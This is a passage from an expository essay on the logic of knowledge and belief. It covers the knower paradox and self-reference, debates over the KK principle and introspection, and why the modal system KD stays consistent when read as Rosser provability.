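If self-reference causes the trouble, one can try to weaken it and leave the axioms alone. De Vos and colleagues compare three systems, two of which divide knowledge or language into levels, and judge all three by the philosopher Susan Haack's requirements for solving a paradox. A solution should be a consistent theory, and beyond the fact that a premise leads to paradox, it should give some other reason for rejecting that premise. It should also remove closely related paradoxes without badly restricting reasoning that people want to keep.

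Brian Skyrms (1978) arranged languages in a hierarchy. The lowest language has no predicate for knowledge or provability. The next can apply such a predicate to sentences of the lowest, the one after that to sentences of both, and so on. The predicate applies to quoted sentences instead of code numbers, so the diagonal lemma cannot be used on it. A sentence about whether S is known always belongs to a higher language than S, so no sentence can be about whether it is itself known. With this restriction, distribution, necessitation, the truth axiom and positive introspection all hold, and the system is consistent if Robinson's arithmetic is.

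The drawback is that the visitor to Smullyan's island could not even consider the native's remark. De Vos and colleagues find Skyrms's system too broad for a similar reason, since it excludes a Gödel sentence about its own predicate. They also find no independent argument for excluding such sentences. The first complaint is a little unfair to Skyrms, because any consistent system that keeps the truth axiom and full necessitation has to exclude λ ↔ ¬Kλ. But the exclusion does make his solution useless to Ahrenbach, who wants the agent to reason about exactly these sentences.

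C. Anthony Anderson (1983) kept the self-referential sentences and instead divided knowledge into levels, with predicates K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on. At level 0, the agent knows whatever Robinson's arithmetic proves. At level 1 it also knows what follows from the truth axiom for K₀, at level 2 what follows from the truth axioms for K₀ and K₁, and so on. Whatever the agent knows at a given level is true, but it knows this only at the next level.

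The sentence λ, "The agent does not know this sentence at level 0", satisfies λ ↔ ¬K₀λ. By the truth axiom for K₀, the agent does not know λ at level 0, so λ is true. The agent can follow this argument and so comes to know λ at level 1, which doesn't contradict its ignorance at level 0. De Vos and colleagues compare the levels to a series of mathematical theories that starts with Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers. Each later theory adds the statement that the previous one is consistent, which the previous one could not prove.

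Anderson's levels capture something about the knower paradox, since a person who works through it seems to step back and see from outside what she could not know from inside. But people don't attach numbers to the word "know". De Vos and colleagues object that Anderson's motivation involves only two kinds of proof, formal ones and informal ones about them, while his system has infinitely many kinds of knowledge. The agent must also never be able to form the sentence "I do not know this sentence at any level". By the truth axioms, it could not know this sentence at any level, so the sentence would be true, but by following this argument the agent would come to know it at some level. Anderson's language prevents the agent from forming the sentence because the level number is a fixed part of each predicate, so the agent cannot generalise over levels, although an ordinary person easily can.

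De Vos and colleagues at first rank Anderson's system highest of the three but finally prefer one that Robert Solovay published in 1976, which needs only one knowledge predicate. It consists of the theorems of GL plus the truth axiom, with modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ) as its only rule. Necessitation still holds inside GL but does not apply to the truth axiom. The agent's knowledge is always true, but the agent doesn't know this in general. In the knower paradox, the logic proves λ but cannot conclude that the agent knows λ.

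Their reason for the restriction is that mathematical knowledge resembles provability in Peano arithmetic, which cannot prove its own soundness, as Löb's theorem shows. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Catalan's conjecture, that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive powers of whole numbers (leaving aside 0 and 1), was presumably always provable in Peano arithmetic, but nobody knew it was true until a proof appeared in 2002. Conversely, mathematicians know that the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic is true, although Peano arithmetic doesn't prove it. Provability is an even less reliable guide to what Zoe knows about her yard. The restriction also leaves her unable to know, in general, that whatever she knows is true, which most people would say follows from the meaning of "know".

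### Axioms that skip the dangerous sentences

Another remedy leaves the language unchanged and restricts which sentences can replace φ in an axiom. In the 1980s, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved that the usual axioms remain consistent for a knowledge predicate if φ ranges only over sentences that an operator language could express. Later work, including Bolander's, allowed more sentences. The agent can still form a Gödel sentence, but the axioms do not apply to it, so nothing follows about whether the agent knows it.

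Bolander identifies self-referential sentences by drawing a graph of which sentences refer to which. An arrow leads from "the agent knows that φ" to φ, from a compound sentence to each of its parts, and from a general statement to each of its instances. A sentence is self-referential if a path of arrows leads from it back to itself. The path from "The agent knows that it does not know that the black block is on the dotted block" ends at "the black block is on the dotted block", so the sentence is not self-referential. One path from the blackboard sentence goes to the instance about the blackboard sentence itself, then to "the agent knows the blackboard sentence", and then back to the blackboard sentence.

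By this criterion, the robot's useful discovery about the striped block is also self-referential. "I know no sentence about the striped block" generalises over all sentences, including itself, so a path leads back to it. Bolander observes that self-reference comes automatically with strong introspection, because when an agent models itself, the model is part of the thing being modelled. Banning every sentence with a path back to itself would therefore remove many of the sentences he wanted a predicate for.

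Restricting the axioms is milder than banning sentences, but it also weakens the logic. Under des Rivières and Levesque's rule, the truth axiom does not cover the robot's general statement about the striped block, since no operator language can express it. The logic therefore does not guarantee that the statement is true if the robot knows it. A purely grammatical rule cannot always add back the harmless general statements and leave out the paradoxical ones, because the same sentence can be either. "I know no sentence on the blackboard" is harmless if the board reads "2 + 2 = 5" and paradoxical if the board contains nothing but the sentence itself.

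Schuster and Horsten suspect that some philosophers who defend introspection for all beliefs tacitly make such a restriction, and ask them to state it. Restricted principles would not be the general laws of belief that Schuster and Horsten are looking for. The same is true of any restriction by levels or types, which is why Gorbow, for one, looks for a solution without levels or types.

### Whether people can reason with such sentences

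All these remedies have drawbacks only if a logic of human belief should cover self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach cites no experiments to show that people can reason about such sentences, and his example, "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", is a harmless one. Since 1+1=2 is true, the conditional is true whether or not anybody knows it, and every frame can accommodate it. People's ease with this sentence is therefore no evidence that they can reason about "I do not know this sentence".

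People can follow the knower paradox line by line, but the reasoning ends in a contradiction, so following it doesn't show that they can reason coherently about the sentence. In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, a 2025 blog post, Schwarz doubts that people can reason coherently even about their own mathematical knowledge and beliefs. He is responding to John Lucas's 1961 argument that the human mind is not a machine. Lucas argued that if it were, there would be a Gödel sentence it could not prove, yet a human being can see that this sentence is true. Schwarz replies that Lucas's argument and the knower paradox rely on almost the same assumption, that a person can come to know a sentence by deducing it from things she knows. If resolving the paradox requires giving up that assumption, Lucas cannot rely on it either.

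Schwarz extends the argument to belief by considering everything that follows in Peano arithmetic from the mathematical sentences a person believes. If a computer could list her beliefs, and they are consistent with arithmetic, then Löb's theorem applies to this larger collection, which therefore cannot contain the statement of its own consistency. He sketches a proof that positive introspection could replace the assumption about the computer. It seems to follow that nobody who is aware of her own beliefs can consistently believe that her mathematical beliefs are consistent. Schwarz concludes that the ordinary concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are "subtly inconsistent", much as the concept of truth is. They work well enough in most contexts, but he would not base a serious philosophical argument on them.

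A reader of the post pointed out that a person has only finitely many beliefs about arithmetic, so one could write out "she believes sentence number n" as a long list of code numbers. The arithmetical statement that her beliefs are consistent would then contain the whole list. Its code number would be larger than any on the list, so it could not be one of her beliefs, for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. She could still believe the English sentence "my mathematical beliefs are consistent", which is not a sentence of arithmetic. Schwarz conceded that this leaves a gap in his argument about belief, though he still suspects a real paradox. The same reader suggested that the Gödel sentence for knowledge may be too long and complicated for a human being to believe. Both agreed that the paradox would still arise for a cleverer agent who could believe it.

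Schwarz's view is awkward for Ahrenbach's two requirements, full self-reference and humanlike belief. If the human concepts of knowledge and belief are inconsistent, no consistent logic can meet both requirements without departing from those concepts. A more hopeful possibility is that one of the axioms was never true of people, and Ahrenbach's candidate is positive introspection.

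## Whether people know what they know and believe

Philosophers call positive introspection for knowledge, Kφ → KKφ, the *KK principle*. According to Das and Salow's *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Hintikka counted Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Spinoza among its supporters, but it has been unpopular since about 2000. Positive introspection for belief, Bφ → BBφ, gets less attention, although it is the version that leads to contradictions about belief. An argument against KK may not apply to the belief version.

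Hintikka defended KK in 1962 and clarified his reasons in 1970. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his argument, which assumes that knowledge requires conclusive evidence. Evidence is conclusive, in this sense, if no further inquiry could give someone who has it a reason to stop believing. If Zoe's evidence that there is a hen left open whether she *knows* there is one, further inquiry could show her that she doesn't know it. That would give her a reason to stop believing it, since people shouldn't believe what they don't know, so her evidence wouldn't be conclusive. Conclusive evidence for φ must therefore also allow her to know that she knows φ.

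Hintikka stressed that this argument concerns a much stricter concept of knowledge than the everyday one. Critics objected that animals and small children know things but lack the concept of knowledge, so they can't know that they know. Hintikka could answer that the critics were using the everyday concept. He didn't recommend the strict concept, because conclusive evidence makes further discussion pointless, and he thought philosophers and scientists should encourage discussion. His defence of KK is therefore no obstacle to someone like Ahrenbach, who wants a logic of human knowledge.

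Whether KK fits everyday knowledge depends partly on what turns a true belief into knowledge. If it is good reasons that the believer can find by reflection, she can usually check that she has them. But a belief might instead count as knowledge because a reliable process produced it, and the believer may have no idea that the process is reliable. For example, Zoe may be excellent at recognising hens by ear but never have considered how good she is at it.

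### Judging a tree by eye

The most influential argument against KK comes from Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000). Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall, or about 17 metres. He can see that it isn't 0 inches tall, but he can't distinguish heights that are only an inch apart. If the tree were 101 inches tall, for instance, he wouldn't know that it wasn't 100. Turned round, this means that if he knows the tree isn't 100 inches tall, it isn't 101 inches tall either. Magoo understands his own eyesight, so he knows that this holds for every height. The argument then goes as follows:

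1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. He knows that he knows this, by positive introspection.
3. He knows that if he knows the tree is not 0 inches tall, then it is not 1 inch tall. This is his knowledge of his own eyesight.
4. He knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall, by distribution from steps 2 and 3.

Step 4 is step 1 with the height increased by one inch, so the reasoning can be repeated. After 666 rounds, it follows that Magoo knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall. By the truth axiom, the tree is not 666 inches tall, which contradicts the fact that it is.

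Besides positive introspection, the argument uses distribution, the truth axiom and two assumptions about Magoo: he knows that the tree isn't 0 inches tall, and he knows the limits of his eyesight at every height. Williamson keeps all four and rejects positive introspection. Without it, Magoo needs another level of knowledge to rule out each further inch. To rule out 1 inch, he must know that he knows the tree isn't 0 inches tall, and to rule out 2 inches, he must know that he knows that he knows it. With ten levels, he can rule out heights only up to 9 inches, and the tree is in fact taller than that.

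The surprise examination may have the same solution. The pupils argue that the exam can't be on the last day of term, because they would expect it by the evening before. They then rule out the day before that in the same way, and so on back to the start of term. Each step relies on their knowing that the previous one works, so each adds a level of knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, the reasoning seems sound for the last day and fairly good for the day before, but by the tenth step something has clearly gone wrong. If the pupils run out of levels of knowledge along the way, that explains why the argument weakens gradually.

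Salow, in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*, gives a model with simpler numbers. You count the people in a lecture room and get 350, but you know that with numbers this large you can easily be wrong by 5. The less accurate your count was, the less you know:

| People in the room | What you know |
|---|---|
| 350 | Between 345 and 355 |
| 352 | Between 343 and 357 |
| 355 | Between 340 and 360 |

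Suppose there are exactly 350 people. Then you know that there are at most 355. But for all you know there *are* 355, in which case you would know only that there are at most 360. So you don't know that you know there are at most 355. In the frame, arrows lead from 350 to 355 and from 355 to 360, but not from 350 to 360, so the frame isn't transitive.

A defender of KK can deny that knowledge always needs such a margin for error. In another model, which Salow adapts from Simon Goldstein, whenever there are between 345 and 355 people, you know that there are, and you know that you know it. But if there are exactly 355, you know that there aren't 356, although you could easily have got the same count with one more person in the room.

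Some philosophers think that a person can know something even when they could easily have been wrong about it. The Internet Encyclopedia repeats an example from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, in which someone drinks pure water beside a woman who has just won the lottery. Had she lost, as she very nearly did, she would have poisoned the water out of malice. Neta and Rohrbaugh say that the drinker still knows the water is pure. But his risk of being wrong comes from another person's luck, whereas Magoo's comes from his own eyesight. Even if the drinker knows, it doesn't follow that Magoo can tell 666 inches from 667.

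### The case for knowing that one knows

The main evidence for KK is that sentences like "There is a hen in my yard, but I don't know whether I know that there is" sound wrong. If people should only say what they know, KK explains why nobody should say this. Suppose Zoe says it and knows that it is true. Then she knows that there is a hen in her yard, and by KK she knows that she knows this. That makes the second half of the sentence false, so she can't know that the whole sentence is true.

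This explanation also rules out some sentences that sound fine. *Iteration and Preservation*, an Oxford thesis, points out that it rules out "I don't know whether I know that" even on its own. Someone who accepts KK and knows that she doesn't know that she knows φ can infer that she doesn't know φ. She would then know that she doesn't know φ, so she wouldn't be in doubt about whether she knows it, but people do have and express such doubts.

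In *Abominable KK Failures*, Dorst derives a stranger sentence from the denial of KK. Kim is a student who knows that Padua is in Italy but is so unsure of herself that she can't know that she knows it. Dorst assumes that if KK can fail, it can fail for someone who is certain of exactly the things she is in a position to know. So Kim is certain that Padua is in Italy but leaves open that she doesn't know it. He also assumes that anyone who is certain of φ and leaves ψ open is certain that if ψ, then φ. Kim is therefore certain, and can know, that *if she doesn't know that Padua is in Italy, then it is in Italy*.

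Nobody would say "If I don't know it, Padua is in Italy" in ordinary conversation. Kim should also accept a strange bet that is off if she knows where Padua is. Otherwise, she wins one cent if it is in Italy and loses a dollar if it isn't. Dorst concludes that KK never fails. Hewson and Kirkpatrick reply that whether one knows such conditionals depends heavily on the correct theory of "if", and that supporters of KK have trouble with them too. Dorst's first assumption is also questionable for real people, who are often certain of things they don't know.

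Das and Salow defend KK by explaining how people find out what they know. Before a holiday, someone wonders whether to pack her address book. She recalls where each of her friends lives and decides that she can leave the book at home. She has answered a question about her own knowledge by thinking about her friends. Das and Salow describe her as following the rule "If p, believe that you know that p". Anyone who follows this rule because she *knows* that p will form a true belief. In this respect the rule is more like a logical inference than like "If the doorbell rings, believe that someone is at the door", which can produce a false belief if a faulty wire makes the bell ring.

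Das and Salow defend a weaker claim than the axiom Kφ → KKφ. They hold only that someone who knows φ is *in a position to* know that she does, and they allow exceptions. She may lack the concept of knowledge, she may know a friend's phone number only in the sense that her fingers can dial it, or the question of whether she knows φ may make her so anxious that she loses the original belief. Das and Salow regard these as exceptions to deductive closure too, so they don't think the exceptions count against KK in particular.

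In *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2024) argue against KK from the fact that some people deny it. Dudley says that he knows he has hands but doesn't have a hundred levels of knowledge about it. If KK is true and he knows he has hands, he knows that he has all hundred levels. But Dudley says only what he believes, and he doesn't believe things that he knows are false. So either KK fails or Dudley doesn't know he has hands. A supporter of KK who denies that Dudley knows he has hands has to say that nobody who disagrees with her in this way knows anything.

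Someone who adopts Das and Salow's weaker version can reply that Dudley is in a position to have a hundred levels even though he doesn't have them. Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that the weaker version no longer explains the odd sentences. Zoe could know that there is a hen and be in a position to know that she knows it, yet not know that she knows it. They also doubt that the weaker version is true, because a person who has read good arguments against KK has evidence that she lacks the hundredth level.

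*Could KK Be OK?* (Greco 2014) appeals to context instead, arguing that KK holds within any one context but can seem to fail when a conversation moves from one to another. In everyday conversation, Dudley knows that he has hands, and by everyday standards he also has every further level of that knowledge. When he starts talking about a hundred levels, the standard for "know" rises. Goldstein and Hawthorne object that a philosopher who modestly denies having a hundred levels of knowledge about anything thereby puts himself in a context where he knows nothing.

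Salow gives a more indirect argument for KK. Opponents of KK need their own explanation of the odd sentences, and Matthew Benton suggested that it is careless to assert something without knowing that one knows it. If so, additional levels of knowing that one knows should make knowledge better. Salow returns to the lecture room and adds a trustworthy oracle, which tells you that your count was not wrong by 1 to 5. If exactly 350 people are there, you can now work out that there are 350, know that you know it, and so on for many levels, because the oracle has removed the nearby possibilities that limited them. You therefore have many levels of knowledge that there are at most 355. But the oracle would have said the same thing if there had been 356. If the room holds at most 355 and a fire-safety officer already needed to recount when the oracle spoke, the officer still needs to recount, despite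 the extra levels.

This counts against Benton's explanation and others like it. Someone can still hold that KK fails and that extra levels have no value in themselves, but she has to explain the odd sentences another way.

### Believing that one believes

Magoo's argument relies on two features of knowledge that belief lacks. The first is the truth axiom, which produces the contradiction at the end. The second is that he can't know what he can't see, which the assumption about his eyesight depends on. He can still *believe* that the tree isn't 665 inches tall when it is 666, so he has no reason to accept "if I believe the tree is not 665 inches tall, it is not 666".

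Williamson has a more general argument that affects belief indirectly. Someone feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. If she knows at some moment that she feels cold, she can't easily be wrong about it, so she still feels cold a millisecond later. If she always knew when she felt cold, she would therefore still feel cold at noon. So at some point she feels cold without being able to know it. The Internet Encyclopedia notes that the argument carries over to every condition that people gain or lose gradually. Belief seems to be such a condition, since conviction can fade. This threatens Bφ → KBφ, which the Kraus–Lehmann system contains. But Bφ → BBφ requires only that the agent believe that she believes φ, and this second belief can be too shaky to count as knowledge.

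There is also a good case that people can find out what they believe. Gareth Evans observed that someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the state of the world, not her mind. Das and Salow take from Alex Byrne the corresponding rule, "If p, believe that you believe that p". Someone who applies this rule to a sentence she believes gets a true belief about herself even if the original belief is false. When Zoe wrongly concludes that there is a hen, she can still correctly conclude that she believes there is one.

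But she only reaches this conclusion if she considers the question, and positive introspection applies whether she does or not. It also requires her to believe that she believes that she believes there is a hen, and so on without end. People can also be wrong about what counts as believing. In another of Goldstein and Hawthorne's examples, Dudley thinks believing something requires being 90% confident of it, when 70% is enough. He is 70% confident that he has hands, so he believes it, but he thinks he doesn't believe it. Both sides argue mostly from imagined cases and from how sentences sound, neither of which shows how often real people misjudge their own beliefs.

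So positive introspection doesn't hold for every belief people have. But the proof of Löb's theorem applies it only to the Löb sentence, where it is much more plausible because the agent is examining that sentence at the time.

### Questions that never came up

Negative introspection is less realistic. Zoe has never heard of axolotls, so she doesn't believe that there is one in her yard. Negative introspection implies that she believes she doesn't believe this, but she has no beliefs about axolotls. Asking her about them wouldn't show that the axiom holds, because the question would make her aware of something new. The axiom also fails for knowledge when someone wrongly thinks she knows where her car keys are.

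The awareness logic of Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern handles such cases by separating two kinds of knowledge. *Implicit* knowledge works like the K of the standard logics. *Explicit* knowledge also requires the agent to be aware of the sentence. An agent that is unaware of φ does not explicitly know φ, and does not explicitly know that it lacks this knowledge. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) develops a variant in which explicit knowledge satisfies the truth axiom and positive introspection but not negative introspection. Implicit knowledge keeps all three, so the variant still contains an S5 operator. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025), players' knowledge of each other's strategies likewise satisfies positive introspection but not, in general, negative introspection.

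Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, shows that negative introspection requires a lot even of a very weak agent. He assumes the truth axiom and *monotonicity*, by which an agent that knows something also knows whatever follows from it. He doesn't assume that the agent always knows tautologies, so there may be a tautology ⊤ that it doesn't know. If the agent knew that it didn't know ⊤, the truth axiom would imply that it doesn't know ⊤, but monotonicity would imply that it does, because ⊤ follows from anything. So an agent that doesn't know ⊤ can't know that it doesn't, and negative introspection fails.

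Rathke concludes that a rational agent cannot know whether she knows everything. But by monotonicity, an agent that doesn't know ⊤ doesn't know anything else. So the theorem shows only that nobody can know that she knows nothing. An ordinary person can still know that there are things she doesn't know.

KK follows from negative introspection and the truth axiom, as in S5, so anyone Williamson persuades to give up KK must also give up negative introspection for knowledge.

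### What Stalnaker's belief loses

Removing KK can also change what an agent believes, as Robert Stalnaker's logic of knowledge and belief (2006) shows. In this logic, knowledge obeys S4, so it has positive but not negative introspection. The agent believes what it knows, never believes both a sentence and its negation, and knows what it does and does not believe. Under the remaining axiom, Bφ → BKφ, an agent that believes something also believes that it knows it. This axiom would make belief and knowledge equivalent in the Kraus–Lehmann system, but it doesn't in Stalnaker's because knowledge there lacks negative introspection. Belief in Stalnaker's logic is very strong, close to complete certainty.

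In this system, believing something amounts to not being able to rule out that one knows it:

Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ

For the left-to-right half, suppose the agent believes φ. Then it believes that it knows φ, so by consistency it doesn't believe that it doesn't know φ. Since it believes whatever it knows, it also doesn't know that it doesn't know φ. For the right-to-left half, suppose the agent doesn't believe φ. Then it knows that it doesn't believe φ, and by inference it also knows that it doesn't know φ. Neither half of the proof uses KK.

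In *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, Klein, Gratzl and Roy drop KK but keep Stalnaker's other axioms. Belief still obeys exactly the laws of KD45, so adding a Gödel sentence for belief would still cause a contradiction.

Alternatively, one can take ¬K¬Kφ as the *definition* of belief. Besides distribution, necessitation and the truth axiom for knowledge, this approach needs only ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ, which is the consistency axiom for belief written in terms of knowledge. With KK, the result is the same as Stalnaker's system. Without KK, they differ:

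| Property of belief | Stalnaker's axioms without KK | Belief defined as ¬K¬K, without KK |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | Kept | Kept |
| Consistency | Kept | Kept |
| Distribution | Kept | Lost |
| Positive introspection | Kept | Lost |
| Negative introspection | Kept | Lost |
| Never believing "φ, but I do not believe φ" | Kept | Kept |

Without distribution, the agent still believes whatever provably follows from any one of its beliefs, but it can believe φ and believe ψ without believing "φ and ψ".

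A model with four worlds shows how this happens. Each world is possible from itself. Worlds 2 and 3 are also possible from world 1, world 4 is possible from worlds 2 and 3, and world 3 is possible from world 4. Only worlds 2 and 4 have a hen. At world 2, Zoe knows that there is a hen, because she considers only worlds 2 and 4 possible. World 2 is possible from world 1, so by the definition she believes at world 1 that there is a hen. At worlds 3 and 4, she can rule out knowing that there is a hen, so she doesn't believe it. At world 3, she also knows that she doesn't believe it. Since world 3 is possible from world 1 too, she believes at world 1 that she doesn't believe there is a hen.

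Zoe therefore believes that there is a hen and also believes that she doesn't believe it. But she doesn't believe the two things together, because she doesn't know both in any world she considers possible. "There is a hen, but I don't believe there is" is a *Moore sentence*, named after G. E. Moore. Klein, Gratzl and Roy prove that an agent with this kind of belief never believes a Moore sentence about itself. A complete set of axioms for such belief requires an infinite series of increasingly strong conditions of this kind.

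In the standard framework, ruling out belief in Moore sentences takes consistency and positive introspection, as *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) points out. But a weaker principle than positive introspection, *weak introspection* (Bφ → ¬B¬Bφ), is enough, because an agent that believes the Moore sentence φ ∧ ¬Bφ believes both φ and ¬Bφ. At world 1, Zoe violates weak introspection and avoids believing the Moore sentence only because she fails to combine her beliefs.

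Klein, Gratzl and Roy also show that this kind of belief has little to do with confidence. Suppose that a hundred people apply for a job and the company will hire two. An agent can believe of each applicant that she will be hired. No two of these beliefs contradict each other, since any two applicants could both be hired, and the agent never combines three of the beliefs. The agent must give at least one applicant a chance of 2% or less. It still believes that this applicant will be hired, and it doesn't believe that she won't be, even though it is at least 98% confident that she won't.

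## Belief without positive introspection

Dropping the two introspection axioms from KD45 leaves KD, which has only distribution, necessitation and the consistency axiom. KD doesn't require the agent to be aware of any particular belief, and it stays consistent whichever self-referential sentences one adds.

The endless chain of worlds, each with an arrow only to the next, can accommodate every self-referential sentence that the notation with B can express. On this chain, the agent believes φ at a world exactly when φ is true at the next world, so the truth of a self-referential sentence at any world depends on only finitely many later worlds. We can assign any truth values beyond world 1000, then work backwards from world 1000 to world 1, giving each sentence the value that makes its equivalence true. All the equivalences then hold at the first thousand worlds, and the same method works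 for any other finite number of worlds.

This extends to the whole chain by *compactness*. If each of infinitely many conditions concerns only finitely many truth values, and every finite set of these conditions has a solution, then all of them together have a solution. So some assignment of truth values makes every equivalence true at every world. Since the chain is serial, the axioms of KD also hold on it.

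This proof does not cover an agent that can do arithmetic and generalise about its beliefs, because the truth of a sentence like "I have infinitely many beliefs" can depend on infinitely many truth values. For such an agent, the proof that KD is safe comes from arithmetic.

### Rosser's kind of proof

In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser improved Gödel's first incompleteness theorem with a new notion of provability. Given a list of all the proofs in arithmetic, a sentence φ is provable in the ordinary sense if a proof of φ occurs somewhere in the list. It is *Rosser-provable* if a proof of φ occurs and no proof of ¬φ occurs earlier.

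If arithmetic is consistent, provability and Rosser provability apply to the same sentences, because no provable sentence has a provable negation. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the two notions coincide. It can still prove that 0=1 is not Rosser-provable. A proof of 0≠1 occurs somewhere in the list of proofs, so 0=1 would need an earlier proof to be Rosser-provable. Only finitely many proofs come earlier, and arithmetic can prove that none of them is a proof of 0=1.

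A person who reasoned like this would keep whichever of two opposite conclusions she reached first and ignore the other. Without first showing that her methods were sound, she could be sure that she would never accept 0=1.

Necessitation holds for Rosser-provability for a similar reason. If arithmetic proves φ, the proof has a definite place in the list, and arithmetic can prove that no proof of ¬φ comes before it. Distribution is harder to guarantee. Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule out a list in which every sentence has a proof and Rosser-provability depends only on the order of the proofs. In such a list, φ→ψ and φ might each be proved before their negations, while ¬ψ is proved before ψ. Then φ→ψ and φ would be Rosser-provable, but ψ would not.

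Whether distribution holds therefore depends on the order of the list. In 1990, Toshiyasu Arai constructed one ordering for which distribution holds and another for which positive introspection holds. No ordering gives both, because the Consistency Disaster would follow.

*Rosser provability and normal modal logics* (Kurahashi 2018) uses a two-stage ordering. The first stage lists proofs in their usual order. The second stage begins only if a sign of inconsistency appears. It takes the sentences proved before that point, which do not yet contradict each other, and adds one more sentence compatible with them. It then arranges all sentences so that each logical consequence of this collection comes before its negation, and every other sentence comes after its negation. The Rosser-provable sentences would then be the consequences of a consistent collection, so distribution would hold for them.

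If arithmetic is consistent, the second stage never begins. The stage matters only because arithmetic cannot prove that it never begins, so whatever arithmetic proves about Rosser-provability must also hold in the second stage. The added sentence lets Kurahashi imitate any finite serial frame in that stage. Every formula that KD does not prove is false in some finite serial frame, so he can show that Rosser-provability under this ordering satisfies exactly the theorems of KD.

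Bφ can be read as "φ is Rosser-provable". The diagonal lemma gives a Gödel sentence, a Löb sentence and every other self-referential sentence for this predicate, and arithmetic proves the equivalence that defines each one. Arithmetic also proves the three principles of KD under this reading. Any contradiction derived from KD and these sentences could therefore be derived in arithmetic, so KD is consistent with them if arithmetic is consistent.

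Schuster and Horsten reach the same conclusion in a different way. In their study of justified belief, the base theory adds KD, with a belief predicate, to Peano arithmetic. They read "she believes φ" as "she gives φ probability 1" and show that the base theory proves no sentence of pure arithmetic that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove.

Rosser-provability also illustrates how positive introspection can fail. If φ is Rosser-provable, arithmetic can prove that it is. But positive introspection requires this proof to come before any proof that φ is not Rosser-provable, and in an inconsistent system it might come after.

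### Being wrong about one's own beliefs

Weak introspection, Bφ → ¬B¬Bφ, doesn't require an agent that believes φ to notice this, only never to believe that it does not. But with a Gödel sentence, even this leads to a contradiction:

1. λ ↔ ¬Bλ. This is the Gödel sentence for belief.
2. Bλ → B¬Bλ, by necessitation and distribution from step 1.
3. Bλ → ¬B¬Bλ, by weak introspection.
4. ¬Bλ, from steps 2 and 3.
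5. λ, from steps 1 and 4.
6. Bλ, by necessitation on step 5. This contradicts step 4.

An agent with positive introspection and consistent beliefs also has weak introspection. If it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ, so it cannot also believe that it doesn't believe φ. The Consistency Disaster requires only this consequence of positive introspection, so a milder replacement for positive introspection avoids the disaster only if it does not imply weak introspection.

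The proof does not use the consistency axiom, because weak introspection already implies it. An agent that believed ⊥ would believe every sentence, including both φ and "I do not believe φ", which weak introspection rules out.

Since λ and ¬Bλ are provably equivalent, a KD agent believes one exactly when it believes the other. Weak introspection for λ therefore requires that the agent not believe λ. This requirement is ¬Bλ, which is equivalent to λ, so the agent satisfies weak introspection for λ if and only if it does not believe that it satisfies it.

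Suppose Zoe is a KD agent. If she believes λ, she also believes that she doesn't believe λ, so she is wrong about her own beliefs. If she doesn't believe λ, she has made no mistake, but she also doesn't believe "I do not believe λ", so for all she can tell, she does believe λ. Either way, she cannot rule out that she believes something while believing that she doesn't.

The agent need not actually make this mistake, which makes the defect less serious. If arithmetic is consistent, Rosser-provability satisfies both positive and weak introspection for every sentence, but arithmetic cannot prove that it does. Similarly, a KD agent can be aware of all its beliefs, as long as the logic does not guarantee this. Solovay's logic of knowledge treats the truth axiom in a similar way.

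People can make the mistake too, as Dudley does when he believes that he has hands but thinks he doesn't believe it. His mistake comes from a wrong theory of belief, which someone could correct. Zoe's uncertainty about λ would remain even if she had the right theory and thought about the sentence as carefully as possible. It is harder to say whether real people would be uncertain in this way. A person who has just considered an ordinary sentence can usually tell whether she believes it, but people who think about λ tend to change their minds.

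### What one can add to KD

Negative introspection leads to a contradiction by a different route. Suppose the agent does not believe λ. By negative introspection, it believes ¬Bλ, which is equivalent to λ, so it believes λ, contradicting the supposition. The logic therefore proves Bλ, and by necessitation the agent also believes Bλ. But since it believes λ, it also believes ¬Bλ, which violates the consistency axiom.

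Negative introspection does not imply weak introspection, so this is a separate problem. Suppose there are three worlds, with a hen only at world 2. World 1 has an arrow only to world 2, while worlds 2 and 3 each have arrows to both 2 and 3. This frame is serial and Euclidean, so the agent has consistent beliefs and negative introspection. At world 1, the agent believes there is a hen. At world 2, it doesn't believe this, because it considers world 3 possible. The agent at world 1 therefore also believes that it doesn't believe there is a hen.

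One might hope to keep a version of positive introspection that skips a level, such as Bφ → BBBφ. Kogure and Kurahashi (2025), in *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements*, survey what provability predicates can satisfy, and they report a result of Lorenzo Sacchetti that rules this out. With self-reference, the axiom yields a relative of Löb's theorem:

B(BBφ → φ) → Bφ

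KD proves that the agent does not believe that it believes ⊥. It therefore proves BB⊥ → ⊥, and by necessitation the agent believes this. Sacchetti's result, with ⊥ for φ, then implies that the agent believes ⊥. Skipping more levels doesn't help, because a similar theorem holds for each number of levels.

Kurahashi did find something that one can add. His logic KDR is KD with the axiom

B¬φ → B¬Bφ

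By an axiom of KDR, if Zoe believes that there is no dog, she also believes that she doesn't believe there is one. Kurahashi constructed an ordering of proofs for which Rosser-provability satisfies this axiom, so KDR avoids Löb's obstacle too. He left open whether any ordering gives exactly the theorems of KDR.

KDR gives the agent some self-knowledge, but only about sentences whose negation it believes. If Zoe is undecided about the dog, the axiom doesn't require her to notice this. KDR also implies that the agent never believes ¬λ. If it did, it would believe that it doesn't believe λ. That is equivalent to λ, so the agent would believe both λ and ¬λ. KDR doesn't settle whether the agent believes λ.

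Added to KD, each of positive introspection, negative introspection and Bφ → φ implies the KDR axiom. They have other consequences in common, and these include principles that are not safe. Take the instance of each one for λ:

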